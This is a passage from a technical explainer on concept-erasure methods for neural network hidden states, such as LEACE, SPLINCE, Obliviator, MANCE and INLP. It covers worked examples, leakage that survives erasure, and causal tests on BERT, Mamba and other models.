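Suppose the hidden states X in the worked example also have a task label Y, which is +1 or −1 equally often and whose covariance with X is t = (1, 1). Before LEACE, a least-squares probe explains two thirds of the variance of Y. After LEACE, only the information in the second entry remains, and the probe explains half the variance of Y, so the interference is 0.25. The covariance between X and Y also shrinks, from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1).

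The method Holstege and colleagues propose, SPLINCE, prevents the covariance from shrinking. Its projection has to satisfy two conditions:

Ps = 0

Pt = t

Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE chooses the one with the smallest mean squared change. For a two-class concept, it still moves hidden states along s, but it uses a different vector u to calculate how far to move them, with u·s = 1 and u·t = 0. The second equation ensures that the edit doesn't change the covariance with the task. In the example, the only solution is u = (1, −1), so SPLINCE turns every point into (x₂, x₂) and sends (3, 2) to (2, 2). The covariance with the task stays at (1, 1), but the mean squared change is 2 instead of 1.5. If s and t pointed in the same direction, no edit could satisfy both conditions.

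SPLINCE removes the same direction as LEACE here, so its advantage disappears if someone refits the task classifier without regularisation. The new classifier can again use only the second entry and explains half the variance of Y, as it would after LEACE. Holstege and colleagues' theorem implies that preserving a covariance does not preserve everything a classifier could learn about the task.

SPLINCE also faces the conflict that He et al. identified between guarding a concept over the whole population and guarding it within each class of an associated task. SPLINCE is designed to keep a linear signal for the task, so the concept must stay linearly readable within at least one of the task's classes. He et al. propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that gives up the overall guarantee and instead equalises the concept's class means separately within each class of the task.

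On the chest X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered most of the linear diagnostic performance lost with LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, chest tubes were about as hard to detect after TC-LEACE as after LEACE. However, someone who sees the edited data can still use the diagnosis to guess who has a tube, since tubes and collapsed lungs usually go together.

### When direction ablation is the same as LEACE

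Researchers who want to suppress a behaviour often ablate the difference between two average hidden states instead of using LEACE or SPLINCE. *MidSteer* calls this steering in erasure mode and proves that it is identical to LEACE if the hidden states have mean zero and their covariance Σ is the identity matrix. Whitening then has no effect, so the direction for reading, Σ⁻¹s, is the same as the direction for moving, s. Centring has no effect either, because the mean is already zero.

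If the covariance isn't the identity, ablation still makes the class means equal, but it changes the hidden states more than necessary unless the difference of means lies along a principal axis. If the mean isn't zero, ablation can also move all hidden states in the same direction. Suppose the overall mean in the worked example were (5, 0). LEACE would leave the mean unchanged, but ablation would set the first entry of every hidden state to 0, shifting the mean by 5 and raising the mean squared change from 2 to 27. No linear classifier could predict the concept from the ablated states, but the later layers would receive inputs unlike any they had received in training.

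Hidden states in real models vary far more along some directions than others, so neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. The experiments in *MidSteer* give some idea of how much this matters, although they mostly concern replacing one concept with another. To replace a concept, *MidSteer* multiplies the subtracted part by a strength β, which multiplies the hidden state's covariance with the label by (1 − β). At β = 1 the covariance is zero and the concept is gone. At β = 2 the covariance has its original size but the opposite sign, so a new probe can detect the concept just as well with the labels swapped.

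One experiment used β = 2 to make an image generator draw motorcycles when the prompt asked for horses. Ablation with doubled strength and the LEACE version worked about equally well, but changed pictures of other things by different amounts. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, pictures of cows changed by 42.7 with ablation and 25.2 with the LEACE version. Ablation also changed pictures of pigs and dogs more. The LEACE version changed pictures of legislators slightly more, by 28.2 compared with 24.6 for ablation.

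The difference was larger in a test that tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in a Llama 2 chat model. The model was also scored out of 10 on how well it still wrote about four unrelated concepts. At β = 5, ablation lowered this score from 8.46 to 3.11 and did not make the model less toxic. The LEACE version left the score at 8.47 and lowered toxicity slightly, from 0.371 to 0.346. At β = 3, both methods left the unrelated concepts intact, so ignoring the covariance may do little harm when the edit is mild.

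LEACE takes more work to set up than ablation because it needs the full covariance matrix, which *MidSteer* estimates from 50,000 examples. Researchers need to estimate this matrix only once per model. Each new concept then requires only its covariance with the hidden states, which took about a minute to estimate from 1,000 prompts on one graphics processor. Since the edit is affine, researchers can merge it into the weights of the layer before it, so the model runs as fast as before.

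### Gender in biographies

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's summary vectors of biographies by removing a single direction. They compared it with INLP and RLACE, which they ran with between 1 and 100 directions. Only LEACE brought gender prediction down to chance with a small edit, though RLACE came close and INLP did not. LEACE also ran about a hundred times faster.

The table shows the accuracy of the profession classifier, a logistic regression, as well as the gap between women and men in its true-positive rate. The true-positive rate is how often the classifier recognises people's professions correctly.

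| | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, same classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, refitted classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

With the original classifier, erasure lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The gap shrank and became less closely tied to stereotypes. Its correlation with the share of women in a profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

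Refitting the classifier recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but restored almost two thirds of the gap that erasure had removed. Both classifiers used the same vectors, so the difference comes entirely from their weights. The original classifier was trained with the gender direction available, and its weights weren't adjusted after erasure. The refitted classifier could put more weight on other features that help predict professions, and some of these evidently differ between women and men in the same profession.

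The gap probably didn't return because LEACE was used instead of another eraser. Gender has two classes in this data set, so Mean Projection would remove the same direction. By the theorem of Holstege and colleagues, a profession classifier refitted without regularisation would therefore make the same predictions after either edit.

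## What can still be decoded at the same layer after LEACE

After LEACE, every class of a concept has the same mean at the edited layer, but the hidden states may still contain the concept. A nonlinear classifier can detect differences that don't affect the means. An eraser fitted on too few examples equalises the means in that sample but not in new data. The concept may also stay decodable within a subgroup, such as biographies of nurses. Finally, the labels may not match the concept the model uses. Each problem needs its own test, and some affect the model's behaviour much more than others.

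### Equal means, different spreads

Suppose one entry x of the hidden state follows a normal distribution around 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first class and 3 in the second. The means are equal, so LEACE leaves x as it is, and no linear classifier beats a constant guess. But values far from 0 mostly come from the second class. The two density curves cross where

exp(−x²/2) = (1/3) exp(−x²/18)

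which gives |x| ≈ 1.57. A rule that assigns everything between −1.57 and 1.57 to the first class gets 88% of that class and 60% of the other right, or about 74% overall if the classes are equally common.

An MLP can compute |x| by setting negative values of x and of −x to zero and adding the results. The average of |x| is 0.80 in the first class and 2.39 in the second, so a linear probe on the MLP's output would find the concept again.

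Researchers can test for this remaining information by training a nonlinear probe on the edited states. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) did this in *MANCE* with 13 language models and three concepts: gender, sycophancy and safety. After LEACE, small MLP probes were still 18.3 percentage points more accurate on average than always guessing the most common answer. If the probes had failed, that would have been weaker evidence that the information was gone, because larger probes or ones with more training data might have succeeded.

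### Why kernel erasers don't transfer

One response is to run linear erasure on a longer list of features. For a single entry x, the list could be φ(x) = (x, x²). Equalising the class means of both features also equalises the variances, which would deal with the example above. Kernel methods extend this idea to very long or even infinite lists. They need only the dot product of any two examples' feature lists, which a formula called the kernel computes without writing the features out. Researchers have built kernel versions of both RLACE and SAL.

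These erasers protect only against classifiers that are linear in the chosen features. Suppose that after such an edit, x is −1 or 1 equally often in one class, while in the other it is 0 half the time and −√2 or √2 a quarter of the time each. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so no linear classifier on (x, x²) can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. But the rule "x² is close to 1", which is nonlinear in x², identifies the first class without error, even though the eraser had already dealt with x².

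Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) argue in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that, for kernel erasers in general, linear erasure in the feature space makes the concept statistically independent of the hidden state only if the features are close to normally distributed. Otherwise, a classifier that combines the same features nonlinearly may still predict the concept.

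Changing the kernel in effect changes the list of features. If the list includes x⁴, a linear classifier can again distinguish the two classes in the example, because x⁴ averages 1 in the first and 2 in the second. This probably explains an earlier finding, which Belrose and colleagues report in *LEACE*, that erasers fitted with one kernel work poorly against others.

Replacing every hidden state with the same vector erases a concept completely, but it also erases everything else. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable to prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting the concept without damaging other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case the hidden states could contain the concept in encrypted form. But trained networks are unlikely to encrypt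 anything, so the conjecture doesn't rule out methods that work well in practice.

### Making the hidden state independent of the concept

Akbari and colleagues reverse the order of the kernel methods. Their eraser, Obliviator, first edits the hidden state and then checks whether any smooth function of the result still reveals the concept. The check uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Take kernel features of the edited state and of the label, form their cross-covariance matrix, and add up its squared singular values:

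HSIC = σ₁² + σ₂² + …

If the features are the entries of the hidden state and of the label, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) is the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, which is zero exactly when the hidden states linearly guard the concept. With a rich enough kernel, HSIC is zero only if the hidden state and the concept are statistically independent, in which case no classifier can use the hidden state to predict the concept.

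Obliviator trains a small network, the encoder, by gradient descent, because no formula gives the edit that minimises HSIC. The encoder lowers the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the output strongly dependent on the original hidden state and, if available, the task label. A second step finds functions of the output that correlate with the information to be kept and have no covariance with the concept. These become the input to a new encoder, and the process repeats until the concept can no longer be decoded.

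Akbari and colleagues tested the result with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the highest accuracy among them. On BERT's vectors, Obliviator lowered that accuracy to about the baseline of always guessing the most common answer. With the best of the earlier methods they tried, it stayed 8 to 14 points above that baseline, depending on the data set and on whether they had fine-tuned BERT.

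Erasing a concept this thoroughly can also remove other useful information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compares Obliviator with the paper's own method on the biographies. By the time Obliviator had reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, which is close to chance, profession accuracy was also about 56%, or 61% if Obliviator had used the profession labels. A logistic regression on the unedited vectors predicts professions with about 79% accuracy. Akbari and colleagues found a smaller loss for newer models, and they describe the loss for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model as mild when the eraser has the profession labels.

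Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the task correlates with the concept. In one experiment by Akbari and colleagues, 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. If both moods are equally common and a classifier's decisions are independent of dialect, it labels the same share r of tweets happy in each dialect. In African-American English, 80% of the tweets are happy, so at least |0.8 − r| of the decisions are wrong. In Standard American English, 20% are happy, so at least |r − 0.2| are wrong. The average of these two error rates is at least 0.3, so accuracy on such data cannot exceed 70%. Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced accuracy more when the samples were more skewed, and attributed this to biased estimates of HSIC. The 70% limit would also contribute if the test tweets had the same skew.

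Obliviator's losses were larger than they had to be, however. Simai and colleagues replaced its objective with a simpler one. They train an encoder e and a decoder d on

‖h − d(e(h), Z)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(h), Z)

The decoder has to reconstruct the hidden state from the encoder's output and the label. Since the label supplies the concept, the encoder can drop the concept without hurting the reconstruction, but it has to keep everything else. On BERT, at about the same gender accuracy, this left profession accuracy at about 74% without using profession labels. On a small Llama model, profession accuracy reached about 81%, compared with 66% to 74% for Obliviator, although gender accuracy was still around 63%.

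Simai and colleagues also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and e(h) is independent of the concept, then e(h) keeps as much information about the hidden state as any function independent of the concept can. This doesn't contradict the conjecture in *LEACE*, because it doesn't show that training ever reaches those conditions. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the information in the hidden state is independent of the concept, which is false for gender and profession.

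### Moving hidden states until a probe fails

A second group of methods works directly against a nonlinear probe. IGBP (iterative gradient-based projection), from *Shielded Representations* (2023), trains a probe with score f(h) and moves each hidden state towards the surface where the score is zero and the probe can't decide:

h' = h − f(h) ∇f(h) / ‖∇f(h)‖²

Here ∇f(h) is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. IGBP then trains a new probe and repeats the process. If the probe is linear and has no offset, the gradient is the same everywhere and the formula reduces to direction ablation, so IGBP is a nonlinear version of INLP.

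In the example with standard deviations 1 and 3, a suitable probe is f(x) = |x| − 1.57. One step moves every positive value to 1.57 and every negative value to −1.57. Only the sign of x is left, and it is independent of the class, so the step removes the concept completely. It also destroys any other information in the size of x.

Avitan and colleagues try to limit such damage by keeping edited states close to where real ones lie. Their method, MANCE, also follows the gradient of an MLP probe, but for each hidden state it first finds the nearest neighbours among the unedited states and the main directions in which those neighbours vary. It keeps only the part of the gradient along those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation. It then reduces the hidden state's component along the resulting direction, moving the state by at most a fixed fraction of the average distance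 to its neighbours. After every eight rounds, it trains a new probe.

The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with two linear edits that take little compute. The first is LEACE. The second removes the two directions along which the classes' covariances differ most, which targets the kind of information left over in the standard-deviation example.

They tested these methods in 119 settings. Eighty used image vectors, and 39 used hidden states from the middle layers of the 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. To measure damage, they checked how much accuracy a probe lost on a related property that the edit should preserve, such as profession when erasing gender. The table gives results for the text settings. Excess accuracy is how many percentage points more accurate a new MLP probe with 128 hidden units was than always guessing the most common answer. The averages include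 only settings where the loss on the related property stayed within the limit.

| | Excess accuracy, 1-point limit | Excess accuracy, 5-point limit | At chance, 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| LEACE and covariance step | 9.6 | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

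MANCE++ had its biggest advantage on gender, which correlates strongly with profession. When a loss of up to 5 points was allowed, it reached chance on 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator on none. Sycophancy was much easier, and Avitan and colleagues consider it already solved by linear methods. The pattern was similar for images. When the properties to preserve were the ones most correlated with the target, MANCE++ stayed within a 3-point limit for 34 of 40 facial attributes, compared with 15 for Obliviator.

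Staying near real hidden states seems to help. Without the local constraint, the same procedure left 10 points of excess accuracy at the 5-point limit and met the limit in only 32 settings. However, that comparison also replaced the individual step sizes with a single fixed one, so it doesn't show which change made the results worse.

The zero in the table probably understates the leakage. For methods that work in rounds, Avitan and colleagues chose the round with the least leakage on the test examples, which favours these methods over LEACE, which has only one result. Their results for Obliviator are also inconsistent, with one comparison counting it as within the 1-point limit in all 39 text settings and another in only 13, with no excess accuracy in those 13. The evidence that MANCE++ leaves much less leakage than LEACE or IGBP is still strong because the differences are so large.

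d_model, a group that trains language-model agents for interpretability research, had agents invent erasure algorithms and scored them against existing ones. It reports that the agents' algorithms beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with edits that were just as surgical. Its announcement gives neither the algorithms nor the accuracies, so nobody can compare them with MANCE++ on that basis. Beating LEACE on this measure is also a low bar, as the table shows.

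### Class means from a finite sample

LEACE removes the difference between the sample means, which points in a slightly different direction from the true one, so a weak linear signal remains in new data. Its size is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and are far apart before the edit. Measure distances in units of the standard deviation within a class. With n examples, each entry of the estimated mean difference is then off by about 2/√n. For hidden states with D entries, the errors add up to a leftover difference of about 2√((D − 1)/n), and the best linear classifier on new data has an accuracy of

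Φ(√((D − 1)/n))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With BERT's 768 entries and 7,200 examples, this comes to 63%. With a million examples it falls to 51%.

A linear probe trained on the sample used to fit the eraser can't detect the leftover direction, because the best linear probe on that sample is a constant. The right test uses three separate samples: one to fit the eraser, one to train a new probe and one to measure the probe's accuracy. In the BERT example, a probe trained on another 7,200 examples would reach about 59%. It falls short of 63% because its estimate of the leftover direction also comes from noisy means.

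Nonlinear erasers have the same problem, perhaps a worse one, because they adapt to the training examples over many rounds. Avitan and colleagues split each text data set into 7,200 examples for training, 2,400 for deciding when to stop training the probes and 2,400 for testing, so the new probes could learn only from the examples used to train the eraser. The test states may therefore still contain some of the concept in a form that those probes could not have learned.

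### Concepts that remain readable within a class of the task

As with the chest tubes, a concept can stay readable within subgroups after LEACE. Suppose 80% of the women in a set of biographies are nurses and 20% are surgeons, the proportions are reversed for men, and one entry of the hidden state has these values after LEACE:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 4 | 10 |
| Surgeons | −6 | 0 |

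The average score for women is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2, and the average for men is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. A linear probe for gender therefore does no better than a constant guess. But within each profession, men score 6 higher than women, so anyone who knows the profession can tell the gender from the score.

He and colleagues call this conditional leakage. They distinguish it from what the task label gives away by itself. Someone who knows only the profession can already guess the gender quite well, with an AUROC of

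(1 + |β|)/2

where β is the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are nurses. The AUROC is 0.8 here, and about 0.885 for guessing chest tubes from the diagnosis in the X-rays.

Comparing only examples within the same task class can detect conditional leakage. He et al. compute the AUROC for the concept within each class and average the results, weighted by the number of pairs in each. In the table above, this conditional AUROC is 1, but a linear probe trained without the profession would get 0.5. An average near 0.5 doesn't rule out conditional leakage, because the concept may still be easy to decode within one class.

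In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in images of faces, conditional leakage remained after LEACE in all four vision models. The results of the ordinary and conditional tests differed more when the two attributes were more strongly associated. In the X-rays, chest tubes were still detectable within each diagnosis. An attack that ignored the diagnosis missed this leakage and made the erasure look successful, because it did worse at finding the tubes than a guess from the diagnosis alone.

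### Labels that miss the model's concept

The labels used to fit an eraser (Z) may differ from the model's own concept (Z′), for example when common misconceptions affect which statements people label as true.

EleutherAI's argument for steering along δ, the difference in means between the labelled classes, covers this situation. Suppose the model reads Z′ with an unknown linear score β·h + α. If this score predicts the labels Z better than a constant guess does, then β·δ must be positive, and no further assumption is needed.

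To see why, suppose β·δ were zero or negative. The average score in class 1 would then be no higher than in class 0. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every score with its class average can't raise the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average then raises the class 1 score and lowers the class 0 score, or leaves them unchanged, which can't raise the loss for any ordinary classification loss. This gives a constant guess whose loss is no higher than the original score's, which contradicts the assumption.

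A push along δ therefore always moves the model's score in the intended direction, and no other direction has this guarantee. Suppose δ = (1, 0) and the model uses β = (1, −2), so β·δ = 1. A push along the unit vector u = (0.8, 0.6), which points roughly the same way as δ, changes the score by 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, the opposite of what was intended. Among unit vectors, δ/‖δ‖ has the best worst case. The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, since β·δ may be positive but tiny.

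The effect of erasure depends heavily on how the labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, so that they depend on nothing in the hidden state except Z′, then δ is shorter than the true mean difference but points in the same direction, so LEACE erases the model's concept as well.

Systematic labelling mistakes change the direction of δ. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second entry is 1 for popular beliefs and −1 for unpopular ones, with all four combinations equally common. When truth and popularity disagree, the labellers go by popularity a quarter of the time. The labelled classes then have means (0.75, 0.25) and (−0.75, −0.25). After LEACE erases the labels, true statements average (0.1, −0.3) and false ones (−0.1, 0.3), so a linear probe for truth itself still beats a constant guess.

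A new probe trained with the old labels would miss this. Detecting it requires labelling some of the data by a different criterion, such as the model's own answers, and probing the edited states again.

### Which leftovers later layers can use

Belrose and colleagues note that a model can't use a concept if no classifier in a class that is expressive enough relative to the model can detect it. Linear classifiers are not expressive enough for the middle of a transformer, because every later layer is nonlinear. But a new probe can learn to use any remaining information about the concept, while the later layers have fixed weights from training on unedited states and may not be able to use it.

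Sampling error is therefore mostly a concern for privacy. The information left over in the BERT example is spread over hundreds of directions, and a probe has to find the right combination of them. Along a typical direction that a later layer already uses, the two classes would differ by only about 0.024 standard deviations. Label mismatch is more likely to leave a behaviour in place, because the model's existing weights already use Z′, and some of the information they use remains after erasure.

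Conditional leakage can also matter. In the example with nurses and surgeons, the same number encodes both profession and gender, so an MLP could combine the two without outside information. Whether a trained model does this depends on its weights.

There is little direct evidence so far on whether models use the nonlinear information that remains. A reader's comment on d_model's announcement describes an experiment with ESM-2, a language model for proteins. The reader removed the mean differences between types of local protein structure, then made a further edit aimed at the shape of the classes. The further edit lowered the probability that the model gave to the correct amino acids by 2%. This suggests that the model used some of the nonlinear information, but the comment mentions no random control, and such a small drop could also come from general damage to the model.

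Running the same test with the stronger erasers is difficult. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of entries from the original hidden state, so researchers can't put it directly back into the model. MANCE avoids this problem, but it has to search for neighbours again for every hidden state in every round.

Simai and colleagues did put edited states back into a model, but for steering. They edited the final hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by decoding each state once as toxic and once as non-toxic, then adding the difference. This lowered the average toxicity of the generated text from 0.163 to 0.074. Adding a fixed vector lowered it to 0.076, with slightly less fluent text. The nonlinear method therefore reduced toxicity only slightly more than the fixed vector, but it would be expected to help least at the final layer, because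 only a linear map remains between there and the next-token scores.

Nonlinear information about a concept that remains after LEACE could matter more if developers erased the concept during training. Belrose and colleagues suggest this as a future use of LEACE, but say the network might then learn to encode the concept entirely nonlinearly.

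## Testing whether a model uses a concept it encodes

Researchers test whether a model uses a concept by changing the model's hidden states and measuring how its outputs change. A direction is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it causes the behaviour. A direction can be one without the other. For example, if a model gives the right answer whenever its hidden state contains either of two clues, each clue is sufficient but neither is necessary.

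Researchers usually want to know whether a concept is necessary for a behaviour, and it can be even if no single direction is. An ablation tests this only if it makes the concept unavailable to the rest of the model, so a newly trained probe has to fail on the edited states. The ablation also has to damage the behaviour more than a matched random control does. Testing whether a direction is sufficient requires a different experiment, such as adding it to a model that doesn't show the behaviour. An ablation could test sufficiency only by removing everything except the direction.

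### Two copies of one label

An ablation can leave a concept in place, as in the earlier example from Jiang, where a hidden state stores a label twice. Let h = (y, y), where y is 1 or −1. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y), and a refitted probe can still recover the label from the second coordinate.

The effect of the deletion depends on which coordinate the model's later layers use. If they use the first, the model fails even though the label is still present. If they use the second, the model works as before, even if it depends entirely on the label. Someone who believed the deletion had removed the label would conclude that the model needs it in the first case and doesn't in the second, and neither conclusion would be justified.

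LEACE removes both copies of the concept. The class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so it moves every hidden state along (1, 1) and maps both classes to (0, 0).

This also works when the copies are noisy. Let h = (y + n₁, y + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are independent, normally distributed noise with variances of 1 and 4. The best linear probe weights the coordinates 4 to 1, because the first copy is cleaner, and gets about 87% of examples right. Deleting the direction (4, 1) leaves the class means at (−0.18, 0.71) and (0.18, −0.71), so a refitted probe still gets about 65% right. LEACE also uses the 4-to-1 weighting to estimate y, but subtracts the estimate from both coordinates:

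r(h) = h − (1, 1) · (4h₁ + h₂)/5

Because the weights add up to 1, y cancels out of both coordinates, leaving only the noise terms (n₁ − n₂)/5 in the first and 4(n₂ − n₁)/5 in the second.

### Refitting the probe in small sequence models

Jiang looked for the same problem in five kinds of trained network with four layers each: a transformer, two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which read a sequence while updating a running summary of it. Each network learned to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (the parity task), the order of three objects as they are rearranged (the permutation task), and how deeply brackets are nested (the bracket task). In each task, the concept the probe reads is also the answer the network has to give.

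The experiment covered 60 training runs, four for each combination of task and network. After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of them. Both exceptions were Mamba networks trained on parity, and only one lost much accuracy. Probe accuracy also recovered when Jiang deleted all the directions that a multi-class probe had used.

On brackets, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy. On the other two tasks, the paper's main text gives losses of 0 to 4.9% for every network, but an appendix lists losses on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. Because the new probes recovered, the size of the loss doesn't show whether the network needs the label.

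Jiang then used INLP to delete one direction after another, up to a limit of 100 of the 128 dimensions, and compared the damage with that from random subspaces of the same size. The measure was the relative drop:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

The drop is 0 if the edit has no effect and 1 if the network falls to chance. On parity and permutations, the average drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and network. The exception was Mamba on parity, which had an average drop of 0.46 and large differences between runs. Random subspaces caused drops of at most 0.039.

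These results clearly show that ablating a single direction can reveal little, but they are weaker evidence about where the networks use the label. On these two tasks, Jiang nearly always edited the states at the last layer. Only the output step follows, and it has to read the answer from those edited states, so the network will almost certainly fail if no linear classifier can find the answer there.

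After INLP removed 23 directions in a Mamba network trained on parity, new probes were only 51.4% accurate, yet the network still solved the task. The final normalisation, which rescales each hidden state, may have made the label readable again, or the probes may have missed a linear signal that the output step could use.

After INLP had removed 100 directions from the LSTM networks trained on parity, new probes still averaged 85.9% accuracy, but the networks had a relative drop of 0.965. The label was still largely available to a new probe but not to the output step, whose weights were fixed, so this drop doesn't show that the networks needed the label. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and network, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before probe accuracy fell to chance.

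The transformer's results on brackets are better evidence of how a network uses a concept, because Jiang edited the first layer and three more layers followed it. All the bracket runs hit the limit, and deleting 100 random directions did great damage. But with only 32 directions deleted, the relative drop was 0.83 for INLP's directions and 0.04 for random ones. The random subspaces matched INLP's only in number of dimensions, so some of this difference could still come from INLP choosing directions along which the hidden states vary more.

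### Larger pretrained models

Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained language models, the transformer Pythia-160M and the state-space model Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. Their hidden states have 768 dimensions, so Jiang raised the limit to 256 directions. The table gives averages over four runs. Chance performance for a probe is 0.5 on parity and about 0.09 on brackets.

| | Probe accuracy before | New probe after INLP | Relative drop | Drop with random directions |
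|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, parity | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba, parity | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Pythia, brackets | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Mamba, brackets | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

INLP did far more damage than random deletion on parity. The difference was smaller on brackets, especially for Pythia, because deleting any third of the hidden state's directions is harmful.

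Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance before the limit. Jiang therefore treats the drops as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. But INLP also removes information other than the concept, which could make the drops too large. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

Jiang attributes the incomplete erasure to wider models storing the label more redundantly. But INLP may need many rounds only because its directions are poorly chosen, as with the erasure of correctness described earlier. LEACE would need to remove just one direction to erase parity, whatever the model's width.

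Deleting a single direction from Mamba reduced its parity accuracy by only 0.02%, partly because of how Jiang fitted the probe. Jiang first divided each entry of the hidden state by its standard deviation. Converting the probe's weights back to the original hidden state requires dividing them by the same standard deviations, so entries that hardly vary get very large weights. In Mamba, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, so deleting it changed very little.

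A second experiment on the same model tested sufficiency with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from a run on one input into a run on another. Jiang copied the hidden state at one position, just before Mamba's last layer, from a run on one sequence into a run on a second sequence with a different answer. This restored 97.5% of the difference in the score for the first sequence's answer on parity, and 98.4% on brackets. The copied state was therefore nearly sufficient for the answer, but because Jiang copied the whole vector, the experiment doesn't show that any particular direction was sufficient.

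Experiments like these can also fail if the researcher trains the probe on one vector and edits another. Mamba's software returns each layer's output separately from the running sum, and someone who stores only the sum gets the hidden state from one layer earlier. At the beginning and end of the model, the earlier and current hidden states differ by more than 90% of the hidden state's length. Jiang first concluded that no layer of pretrained Mamba was sensitive to ablation, but that result came from editing the wrong vector.

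### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues had already used INLP to test whether models use the concepts they encode. They call the test amnesic probing because it makes the model forget a concept. They first check that a probe can read the concept, then erase it and measure how much worse the model does at its original task. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions. In a second control, they give the correct labels back to the model and retrain its output step, to see whether the missing concept accounts for the drop in performance.

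If accuracy recovers when the edited model is given the correct labels for the erased concept, the edit probably removed little else that mattered; otherwise, it destroyed other information too. But correct labels can also help an unedited model, as Elazar and colleagues found when they raised BERT's accuracy by 3 to 4 points this way, so an edited model that only returns to its original accuracy has not quite fully recovered.

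They tested six properties of words and phrases. Removing named-entity labels, such as person or place, lowered BERT's word accuracy from 94.00% to 83.14%, while the random control lowered it only to 92.56%. Removing phrase boundaries did not hurt BERT, although probes could read them well. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had virtually no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT, though six properties are too few to measure a correlation precisely.

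In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. A harder version, closer to how BERT was trained, hid the word. Removing coarse part-of-speech information then lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 33.28%, while removing random directions lowered it to 54.55%. Accuracy fell most on function words, by 74 points on conjunctions and 66 on determiners such as "the", compared with 9 on nouns.

The wrong answers also suggest that BERT had lost information about parts of speech. In one sentence it replaced "and" with "rotate". At 12,700 positions where the text had a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after. General damage would be less likely to produce this pattern of errors.

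### Collateral damage from INLP

INLP removes so many directions that its random control can become meaningless. In the original experiment on fine-grained parts of speech, it removed 585 directions, and removing the same number of random directions left BERT with 56.47% accuracy. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, INLP needed 765 directions, and the control did even more damage than INLP. The original experiment therefore seemed to show that BERT uses fine-grained parts of speech, but the repeat could not support that conclusion.

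The same tests were run with LEACE and Mean Projection. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, which was 94.12% before any edit. Dependency labels describe a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.

| | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Random control for INLP | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
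| Mean Projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

INLP did less damage than its random control on two of the three properties, so it gives no evidence that BERT uses those two. LEACE did more damage than its control on all three, though its effect was much smaller than INLP's. The INLP results alone might suggest that BERT can hardly predict a word without its dependency label, whereas LEACE suggests a loss of about seven points.

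The difference in accuracy loss between Mean Projection and LEACE is also collateral damage. Both remove the same directions for these labels, but Mean Projection moves the hidden states further, and BERT's output step can't adapt to that. Erasing dependency labels lowered BERT's accuracy by 14.6 points with Mean Projection and by 7.3 with LEACE. Half of Mean Projection's effect therefore comes from where it puts the edited states, although these figures are from a single run.

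The test with returned labels supports the same conclusion. With the correct dependency labels and a retrained output step, BERT reached 96.58% accuracy after LEACE and 96.75% after Mean Projection, but only 87.06% after INLP. Returning the labels could not make up for the other information that INLP had deleted. Accuracy recovered about equally after the two smaller edits because retraining lets the output step adapt to the moved states.

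### Part of speech at different layers of BERT

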